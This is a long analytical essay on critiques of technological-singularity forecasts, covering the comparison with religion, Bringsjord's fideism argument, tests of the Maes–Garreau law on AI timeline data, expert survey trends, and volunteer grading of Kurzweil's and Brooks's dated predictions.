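The philosopher Diane Proudfoot first describes the resemblance between singularity forecasts and religion, then argues that the promise of immortality may not make sense. Her chapter "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" appeared in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of papers with replies. She gives the name "techno-supernaturalism" to ideas she finds in Kurzweil, Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In these ideas, a program replaces the soul, and a simulation run by future machines replaces resurrection. Kurzweil advises people to squint at the singularity from the corner of the eye, as they would at the sun. Proudfoot compares this to St Anselm's statement that he could not look directly into the light in which God dwells.

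According to Proudfoot, the promise depends on what Kurzweil calls patternism, the theory that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern continues. Suppose a technician scans Ann's brain and, after her death, starts two copies of the file. The theory implies that both copies are Ann, and therefore that they are the same person. This is hard to believe, since they have had different experiences since they started, and one may live online while the other lives in a robot on a distant planet. A rule against making second copies would not help, because whether the first copy is Ann should not depend on whether somebody makes another.

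Upgrading the copy raises a further problem. If Ann is an exact pattern, her first software upgrade ends her life. If she survives whenever the new pattern is close enough to the old one, a thousand small upgrades could each preserve her and still leave something nothing like her. To fix this, Proudfoot suggests letting "this is Ann" be true to some degree, such as 0.7, but she wonders whether it is any comfort to hear that it will be partly true that you survived.

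Proudfoot accuses Kurzweil of relying on faith. He concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, which contradicts patternism, but he writes that his philosophy "remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false. The comparison is a little harsh, because philosophers often keep a theory while they try to solve a puzzle it raises. But Kurzweil has admitted the puzzle and still promises immortality.

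Francis Heylighen, who replied to Proudfoot in Eden and colleagues' collection, agreed about the religious parallel but dismissed this kind of argument as "analytic nitpicking" that working scientists can ignore. Someone deciding whether to let a clinic destroy her brain in exchange for a copy would find it harder to ignore. Proudfoot says in a note that her argument does not affect most of the singularity hypothesis. Good's intelligence explosion, for example, does not require any person to survive in software.

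### Nordmann on extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity*, part of the IEEE Spectrum report, Nordmann (2008) denies that technological progress has accelerated at all. His grandmother was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, saw men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it", as well as computers and the contraceptive pill.

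One reader had the same impression until he listed what had changed since about 1957, from pacemakers to container shipping. He concluded that people forget how much has changed. Both he and Nordmann were choosing what to count, which was also the weakness of Modis's milestones. Nordmann's mortality figure is better evidence because it does not depend on a choice of inventions, but it does not clearly show that his grandmother saw more change than he has. In the United States, deaths of children under five have fallen by nearly 80 percent again since 1960, although far fewer lives were left to save.

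His main complaint is that forecasters extend a trend without asking what produces it. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute from their brains, and by 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts projected that the rate would match speech by 2020. That projection depends on the choice of curve. Speech runs at about 6,000 bits a minute, counting 150 words of five letters at eight bits a letter. A twentyfold rise every four years would have reached that rate by about 2013, while adding the same number of bits each year would have given only about 22 letters a minute by 2020.

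Nordmann thought that neither curve accounted for the real obstacle. Users had to concentrate so hard on each bit that the method was far more tedious than talking, and removing that burden would require much better knowledge of how thoughts relate to events in the brain. Engineers later avoided part of the problem by decoding the movements that a person attempts when trying to speak. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who had lost her speech could communicate through brain implants at 62 words a minute, about 40 percent of the speed of conversation, with about one word in four wrong. The projection was too optimistic, as Nordmann expected, but the obstacle he named was less difficult than he thought.

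The charge of irresponsibility comes from a second example, new devices that take many measurements from a single drop of blood. Some people expect these to lead to a Moore's law for diagnosis, and they worry about the ethics of telling patients that they will develop incurable diseases. Nordmann replies that doctors already have more data than they can use, and that this situation is a very long way off. Meanwhile, the debate draws attention away from the moral problems of technologies already in use.

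He also explains how such claims get past experts. A scientist is usually quick to attack an extravagant claim in her own field, but in a large project that joins several fields she has to take her colleagues' claims on trust, and everyone wants to believe that the combination will achieve something wonderful. So "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". This account is plausible, though Nordmann offers no data on how often this happens or how much attention it diverts.

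The reader with the long list also objected that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence. Nordmann hardly discusses the important question, whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. This is a serious gap, because Chalmers's argument does not need an accelerating trend. To show that the forecasts waste attention, Nordmann needs to show both that the arguments for the singularity are bad and that it is very improbable, because preparing for an unlikely event can be sensible if the stakes are high and preparation takes decades.

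### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a more political version of this complaint in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members of these movements mostly hope that technology will transform humanity, or worry about the very long-term future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and ideas and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the promise of an AGI utopia helps companies excuse present harms, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

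Proudfoot's chapter opens with the biologist Julian Huxley, who is part of this lineage. He called for a new religion that would use the findings of science, helped to popularise the word "transhumanism", and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had answered an earlier version of the critique in 2023. They objected that it ignores left-wing transhumanists and treats a quarrelsome set of groups almost as a conspiracy. The groups do disagree about a great deal. Kurzweil looks forward to superhuman AI, while Yudkowsky, whom the critique groups with him, campaigns to stop anyone from building it. Intellectual descent from eugenicists also has no bearing on whether the forecast for 2029 is correct.

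Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not depend on the TESCREAL acronym. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose. A system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can say what a complete safety test would include. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for specific tasks. This is an objection to pursuing AGI, and it would apply even if Kurzweil's dates were right.

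### Bringsjord's argument

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make the most exact form of the charge in "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", another chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. Fideism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*, is the view that faith is independent of reason, or even opposed to it. The argument in their chapter amounts to this:

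1. Belief in a momentous, unseen and distant event must rest on argument, on perception or on faith.
2. The arrival of vastly superhuman machines within a century is such an event.
3. Nobody can perceive it, or anything that makes it evident.
4. The main argument for it is the one Chalmers gives, and at least one of his premises is no more likely to be true than false.
5. So those who believe in it do so on faith.

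They grade the premises on a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The middle grade is "counterbalanced", for propositions on which a rational person would not bet either way. The grades above that are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident (like the presence of a cup you see in front of you) and certain. Believing a conclusion on the basis of an argument requires valid reasoning from premises that are all at least probable. They accept that Chalmers's reasoning is valid, so their verdict depends on how high his premises rank.

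They mostly attack the first premise, that people will create human-level AI. To show that it is not certain, they describe a consistent situation in which it is false. In this situation, the human mind can do what no ordinary computer can, like a theoretical machine that completes infinitely many steps and then carries on. If AI systems are ordinary computers, and people design them by ordinary computation, AI can never reach the human level. They add that we cannot rule out this view of the mind beyond reasonable doubt, so the first premise is not established beyond reasonable doubt either.

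Being uncertain in this sense is a very small fault, since it is also logically possible that the sun will not rise tomorrow. The authors think their scenario also weakens Chalmers's other two premises, but it does not bear on them. Those premises concern what would happen after human-level AI existed, and human-level AI never exists in the scenario.

Michael Anissimov, replying in the same volume, found no good reason to think that brains exceed ordinary computers, and most cognitive scientists would agree. Chalmers had addressed the possibility that brains do in 2010. His argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer, or even a computer. If the brain depends on some exotic physical process, engineers might be able to build machines that use the same process.

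"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012) next denies that the premise is evident, because people see nothing to suggest human-level AI is coming. "A sharp toddler of today", it says, "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse. It adds that no machine of the time could turn the mathematical description of a function into a program that computes it, even for functions as simple as those in a beginners' class. In an earlier abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) treated such observations as evidence *against* a singularity.

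This evidence has since changed. AI systems now converse fluently, and the models in METR's tests complete many software tasks that take skilled people hours. Read strictly, the paper's programming challenge is impossible for people too, because mathematicians can describe functions that no program computes. Machines passed the beginners' version long ago. Anyone who counted these failures as evidence against human-level AI in 2012 should now count the successes as evidence for it. The successes do not make human-level AI evident, since a system can program well and still lack other human abilities, such as learning continuously on the job.

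The remaining grade is "probable". The authors note that AI, on a generous view of its history, began with Aristotle's logic more than two thousand years ago, and that machines still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument" and add another about machines above the human level, the subject of Chalmers's second premise. They argue that people who claim such machines will probably arrive must know what the extra intelligence would consist of. The authors searched the literature and found no account of it. Greater speed would not count, they say, because a fast machine that plays perfect chess by trying every line is doing something trivial.

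Vernor Vinge replied that speed would be enough if the mind being sped up were as capable as a person's. At a thousand times human speed, such a mind would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. He called this "weak superhumanity" and expected much more from real superintelligence. The demand by Bringsjord and his co-authors also seems too strong in general. A coach with a stopwatch can know that one runner is faster than another without knowing why. They could answer that nobody has a stopwatch for general intelligence, but that would be a problem of measurement and would not show that the forecasters rely on faith.

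The framework is also more lenient than the authors intend. If each of three premises has a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all are "probable", but the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. Someone could meet the authors' lowest standard for rational belief and still hold a belief that is probably false. For the argument to make its conclusion more likely than not, the premises' probabilities would need to average about 79 percent.

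Chalmers's argument allows for centuries, and he would not claim that much within one. The authors set a limit of one century because they wanted to assess the foreseeable future. Their charge therefore applies better to people who are confident of a singularity by 2045 than to Chalmers.

The word "fideist" fits even Kurzweil badly. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" defines a fideist as someone who thinks people ought to believe without evidence. Kurzweil offers many charts because he thinks people should believe on the evidence. If his charts are poor, he has reasoned badly, but he is still appealing to evidence. Vinge argued that strict proof is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind some faith among entrepreneurs, since without it there would be fewer failures but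 also fewer inventions.

Bringsjord and his co-authors write that their argument "in no way implies" that the forecast is false, and they compare singularity believers to friends who hold religious beliefs without proof. They are less careful about their own opinion that people are "highly unlikely" ever to create human-level AI. By their standards that opinion also needs probable premises, and they admitted that they did not have much of an argument for it.

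### If the machines arrive on schedule

If a machine could do the full range of human mental tasks by the end of 2029, Horgan's comparison with religion would still aptly describe the conferences, but few people would care. Nordmann could still say that the forecasters had reasoned badly and been lucky. His advice to concentrate on present problems would look much worse, because people would already face the problem he had set aside and would have had less time to prepare for it.

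If a machine matched human intelligence, Bringsjord and his co-authors would have to reclassify Chalmers's first premise as "evident", since anyone could watch the machine at work. They could still maintain that people who believed it in 2012 had too little evidence. The second and third premises would remain open, and so would the forecast for 2045, because a machine that matches people might not be able to design a much better one.

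Gebru and Torres would probably argue their case more strongly, because the company that owned the machine would have a lot of power. Proudfoot's objection would not change. Even if a copy of Ann passed every test of intelligence, remembered her childhood and insisted that it was Ann, her family would still not know whether she had survived.

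## The charge of wishful thinking: do predicted dates fall within the predictor's lifetime?

Someone who hopes to escape death by becoming software needs the technology to arrive before they die. Critics suspect that this hope influences the dates forecasters choose. This charge is easier to test than the comparison with religion, because anyone can compare a predicted date with the forecaster's date of birth.

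### Maes, Brooks and Kelly

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues seriously expected to copy their minds into computers. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks in his book *Flesh and Machines*, Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and had plotted each predicted date against the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Brooks reported that the years matched for every forecaster.

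Nobody can check this result, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed that people tend to expect other technologies within their own lifetimes too. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, combined the two observations into a law named after both people. He defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The law reads: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

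Kelly also tried to replace the missing data by gathering, with a researcher's help, all the singularity predictions he could find and charting them against the forecasters' birth dates. In half the cases, the predicted date fell before the forecaster's death, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. The chart gives Kelly's law little support, because half falls short of "most" even with such a generous lifespan.

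Whether a predicted date falls within the predictor's lifetime can depend on the lifespan assumed. Kurzweil, born in 1948, turned seventy in 2018. He will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, the two dates he predicted. Both dates fall outside his assumed lifetime by Maes's measure but within it by Kelly's.

### What would refute the law

As Kelly worded it, the law is false if no more than half of favourable predictions fall within the forecasters' lifetimes. But confirming it would be very weak evidence of wishful thinking. If every forecaster said "in twenty years" and everyone lived to 80, all the forecasters under 60 would fit the law, even if none of them had considered their own death.

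Kelly himself offers an innocent explanation, that people find it hard to picture the world after they die and so place whatever they can picture before then. Brooks's own forecasts fit the law for another innocent reason, which is that he chose a cut-off date. The list of dated predictions he published on his blog in 2018 stops at the start of 2050, when he will be 95 and expects to be too tired to argue about them. He used the label "Not In My Lifetime" instead of giving later dates.

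Maes's observation was more specific, since her colleagues' predicted dates fell close to the *end* of their lives. If that is a general pattern, a thirty-year-old would expect the technology in about fifty years and a seventy-year-old in about ten. The predicted wait would shrink by roughly a year for each year of age, and the gap between the predicted date and the forecaster's expected death would usually be close to zero. Data showing no relationship between age and predicted wait would refute this stronger version.

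### Armstrong and Sotala's test

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the stronger version of the charge. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which had paid for the data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched literature dating back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

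Few forecasters had attached a probability to a year, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range, the median of a survey, or the year to which someone gave a 50 percent chance. If someone had predicted only partial AI or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he also included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he classified as a non-expert prediction and no longer believed.

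To test the law, Armstrong and Sotala subtracted each forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, which they could do for 55 predictions. Twelve of these, or 22 percent, fell within five years before or after the expected death, and they concluded that the law was false for these data.

Some dates would fall that close by chance, so the 22 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison, which Sotala's first pass provides. He used one prediction per person and assumed that everyone would live to 80. Of 37 predictions, six fell within five years of the expected death, as Armstrong reported in *AI timeline predictions* (2012), and 21 fell within twenty years. If those 21 were spread evenly over the 41 years, five or six would fall in the middle eleven, so there was no sign of bunching around the expected death.

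The data didn't support Kelly's looser wording either. Sotala found that 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the forecaster's lifetime. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 did.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a preference for dates about twenty years away. About a third of the dates, 34 of 95, lay 16 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough away that he will have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A twenty-year forecast is not suspicious in itself, but the same forecast made in 1970 and again in 2010 cannot have been right both times.

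They also reported that experts and non-experts predicted almost identical waits, and concluded that expertise added nothing. They had expected this because people become good judges when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about a machine that has never existed.

### Corrections to the data

The finding about experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) wrote that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. One of its eight possible entries, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. It appeared 62 times, exactly the number of "experts" in their paper.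 Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

AI Impacts also cleaned up the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years, and by adding some missing predictions. This left 65 predictions, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. AI Impacts also pointed out a weakness in Armstrong's midpoint rule. Someone who says "within about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who says "in about 100 years", but the rule puts their dates fifty years apart.

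The forecasts differed clearly by the forecaster's occupation. The medians below come from AI Impacts and cover predictions made since 2000, while the shares come from an analysis by Armstrong that Grace published.

| Group | Median date | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
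| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. The 18-year difference between the two kinds of researcher has at least two possible explanations. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or people who already think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it.

The finding about lifetimes still held after the corrections. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, so age accounted for about 0.03 percent of the variation. If all the forecasters had predicted the year of their own death, the correlation would have been close to −1. A few forecasts of a century or more could hide a weak relationship, but they are unlikely to hide one as close as Maes described.

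The evidence that forecasters always choose dates about the same number of years ahead is weaker than it first appeared. AI Impacts confirmed that the time between prediction and predicted date was similar for predictions made before and after 2000, but most of them were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity is unsurprising. The six predictions made before 1980 all gave dates less than thirty years away, which was the overall median.

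### Other signs of wishful thinking

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* counts the failed test as some evidence against wishful thinking. But the test used predictions of human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from death, whereas Maes had looked at predictions of uploading, which might. Her original claim therefore remains untested and could be true.

Wishful thinking could also affect predicted dates without making them depend on age. If all forecasters subtracted ten years from their honest estimates because they would love to see an intelligent machine working, the correlation between predicted date and age would not change.

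Money is one possible source of this kind of bias. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, found that 91 percent of surveyed staff at the company expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The staff have a financial interest in rapid progress, and people who expected little from AI would probably not have applied to work there.

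The staff may also know more than the public, or at least have more experience with the tools. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The survey cannot separate the effect of interest from those of selection and knowledge. The outcome in 2030 will show which group was closer, though a biased forecaster could still have been right.

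Published forecasts are also a biased sample, because people with something exciting to announce are more likely to publish one than people who expect little to happen soon. AI Impacts checked for this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the difference was on the order of a decade.

Surveys of the general public make it harder to blame early dates on professional enthusiasm. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that Americans gave a 50 percent chance of such a machine by 2026. It also describes a study by the AI researcher Toby Walsh in which the median expert answered 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI answered 2039. In the MIRI data, by contrast, people outside the field gave the latest dates, but they were few and had chosen to publish a forecast, perhaps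 to dispute somebody else's.

Repeated postponement is a more telling sign of wishful thinking. If someone postpones a prediction each time its deadline approaches, as Elon Musk has done, they probably didn't base the date on the evidence. Kurzweil does well on this measure because he has kept to 2029 since 1999.

### Forecasts that were too late

Wishful thinking should produce dates that are too early, but recent surveys suggest that many experts have erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, compared their forecasts with recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress. The panel could be too cautious about test scores and still be right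 about human-level AI, since a system that does well on tests may lack other abilities. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that experts as a group are prone to wishful thinking.

Expert dates have also moved closer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found a median estimate of a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts has asked a similar question four times, defining the term as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median dates:

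| Year of survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The figure in the last column fell by 27 years in eight years, whereas it would have stayed the same if experts always thought AI was twenty years away. But the latest figure, about 18 years, is in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common, and if it is still about 18 years in the 2030s, their suspicion will be much more plausible.

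Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should move their dates earlier about as often as they move them later. Three revisions in a row would then all be towards the present one time in eight by chance, so this is only weak evidence that the previous forecasts were too late.

The wording of the question affects the answer more than any of these revisions. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. The gap is odd because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain it. The median for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

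The sample is another limitation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its respondents as having published at leading AI venues. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, according to Portfolio, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

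Predicted dates are much earlier under a looser definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought it already existed and another 44 percent expected it within five years. The poll is too small to be strong evidence.

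People can also have reasons to hope that AI comes late. Someone who enjoys her job may not want to believe that a machine will soon do it. Sacher and colleagues found that only 5 percent of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. Wishful thinking could have influenced either group's answers.

AI Impacts suggests that a better test for wishful thinking is whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. The surveys give a rough indication that hope is not the main influence. Between 2023 and 2024, the median date moved five years closer, while the median estimated chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 5 to 10 percent. A proper test would compare each researcher's two answers, because those who expect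 AI soonest may not be the ones who fear it most.

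## Kurzweil's dated predictions checked against events

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has a chapter of predictions for each of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He rated his 2009 predictions 86 percent accurate. Independent graders judged a little under half of them correct, and about a quarter of his 2019 predictions.

### Kurzweil's own score

In January 2010 Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108 and that it was unfair to single out seven. By his count, 89 were entirely correct, 13 were "essentially correct", three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one, which he had meant as a joke, was wrong. The first two groups total 102 of the 108, or 94 percent.

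By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. The number of predictions in a chapter of prose depends on the judgement of the person counting. He rated 115 of them entirely correct (78 percent), 12 essentially correct (8 percent), 17 partially correct (12 percent) and three wrong (2 percent). His admirers quote the combined 86 percent for the first two groups. The programmer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, cites Peter Diamandis as an example of such an admirer. The score fell by eight points within a year, although the book had not changed, mainly because the number of "partially correct" predictions rose from three to 17.

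Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He argues that the book made its predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. This is a good answer to someone who said the technology would never come, but it is less useful to an inventor deciding when to launch a product, and Kurzweil says he started forecasting for that purpose.

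Kurzweil's complaint about selection is fair, however. We can't judge how his other predictions did from seven that a critic picked because they failed. A fair assessment has to cover all his predictions or a random sample.

### What counts as "common"

In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, wrote that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

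One of his examples is a prediction that displays built into eyeglasses would project images directly onto the eyes. Critics marked it false because almost nobody owned them. Kurzweil replied that he had never said the displays would be common. He pointed to products from Microvision, Brother and NEC, and to a US Army brigade that had used them for several years. But researchers at the University of Washington had built one in the early 1990s, so if one working device is enough, the prediction was true before he made it. It was false if it meant that ordinary people would use the displays, a reading Kurzweil had encouraged in a 2005 talk when he said that by 2010 images would be written "directly to our retina".

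Kurzweil gave a rough quantity for telephones that translate speech, predicting that they would be "commonly used". By his own account, the first such products reached the market between June and October 2009. One of them, Jibbigo, later became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. Kurzweil conceded that one could argue about how common this was, but said he had not predicted that the software would be ubiquitous. If he and a critic had agreed in 1999 that "commonly used" meant monthly use by one phone owner in ten, he would almost certainly have lost, because the apps were only a few months old. He would have won with a few months to spare if the agreed meaning had been "on sale to the public". Without an agreed definition, both he and his critics could claim to be right.

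The dispute over three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, is easier to judge. Kurzweil had predicted that these too would be in common use, and he told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors being made were of this type. Rennie replied by citing a market survey's projection that even in 2015 such chips would have about 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest. In October Kurzweil claimed more narrowly that most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices were three-dimensional. He quoted a similar 6 percent projection himself but still denied that his prediction was false.

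Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. At the end of 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia began operating in 2012. A critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both were describing the same error, because if speed doubles every year, a machine that is three years behind schedule has an eighth of the predicted speed.

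Kurzweil also interprets ordinary words generously. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and rated this essentially correct. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on a person's desk, and expected multi-core processors to supply the rest. He cited a jacket with up to 24 pockets for gadgets as evidence that computers are commonly embedded in clothing. He reasonably argues that "personal computer" should not mean only what shops sell under that name, since a smartphone does much of what a 1999 computer did. But a grader who can widen a word's meaning, leave "common" undefined or add two years to the deadline whenever he needs to will seldom mark a prediction wrong.

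Some of Kurzweil's predictions, however, are falsifiable. He predicted, for instance, that the US economy would grow continuously until 2019, but it shrank during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009.

Rennie also doubted that the successful predictions showed much foresight. Admirers praise Kurzweil's 1990 book for predicting that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals of the state-backed Minitel system to look up phone numbers and send messages. The prediction was still correct, but a forecaster deserves less credit for predicting something that was already happening elsewhere.

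### Grading by volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of AI forecasts and lifetimes, wanted a score that came from neither Kurzweil nor a critic with a list of failures. He first graded ten randomly chosen predictions and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one that he could not classify. He then divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them, in random order, as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. The volunteers accepted any prediction that had come true by 2011.

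The volunteers made 531 assessments. They chose "true" 27 percent of the time, "weakly true" 15 percent, "cannot decide" 11 percent, "weakly false" 14 percent and "false" 32 percent. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the assessments, but giving each person equal weight changed the results very little. Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that a second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly, although its members did not receive the statements in random order.

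In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers, of whom 24 graded every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

| Grader | Year predicted | Predictions counted | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
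|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

"Right" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true", and some rows miss 100 because of rounding.

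These results are also relevant to Rennie's charge. The first group of volunteers chose a plain "true" or "false" 59 percent of the time and gave up on only about one statement in nine, so people could check most of the predictions. A few were obscure. In one for 2019, Kurzweil writes that people's own learning will take up more and more of most jobs, and that this complicates "the issue". A reader of Armstrong's call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, asked what Kurzweil meant.

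The percentages depend on how the grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, scoring the sentence 50 percent. Most people would call the whole sentence a miss, since anyone could have predicted ordinary local roads. Of the statements about 2019, the one with the best score was that a human underclass would still exist. Everyone who graded them agreed that five others were false. All five assumed that virtual reality would be convincing and popular, so splitting the text can also count one mistake several times.

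There is also no good baseline for judging these scores. A score of 42 percent would be poor on true-or-false questions, where guessing gets half right, but 2009 could have turned out in far more than two ways. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes him as an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Armstrong suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have predicted 2019 much less accurately, though he had no comparison group to test this. The Long Now Foundation, whose website hosts public bets, and the critics who check Kurzweil's predictions think he deserves praise for making them publicly.

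### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He did not predict that anyone would have created it by then.

Nobody had created superhuman intelligence by the end of 2023. The best AI systems could write fluently and pass many professional exams, but they also invented facts and failed at tasks that an ordinary office worker could do. It is harder to say whether the means to create superhuman intelligence existed by then, as Vinge had predicted. His defenders can argue that he was right if a laboratory builds a superhuman machine in 2028 by running the methods of 2023 on larger computers, but he was wrong if the machine depends on an invention from 2026. Nobody could grade the claim when it fell due, a fault Rennie also found in Kurzweil's predictions. Vinge's outer date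 for superhuman intelligence, 2030, will be easier to check, but a miss would not strictly refute him because he said only that a later arrival would surprise him.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Sceptics should have to meet the same standard. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few both ways. He has reviewed them every January since, marking each date that has come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

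Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. He was plainly wrong that private companies would be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in the business last flew in June 2024, and the other announced a two-year pause in January 2026. He also expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that remembers long-term context and does not fall into repetitive patterns. He grants that chatbots now avoid the patterns but says they lack the memory. Someone else might count the notes chatbots save about earlier conversations as memory.

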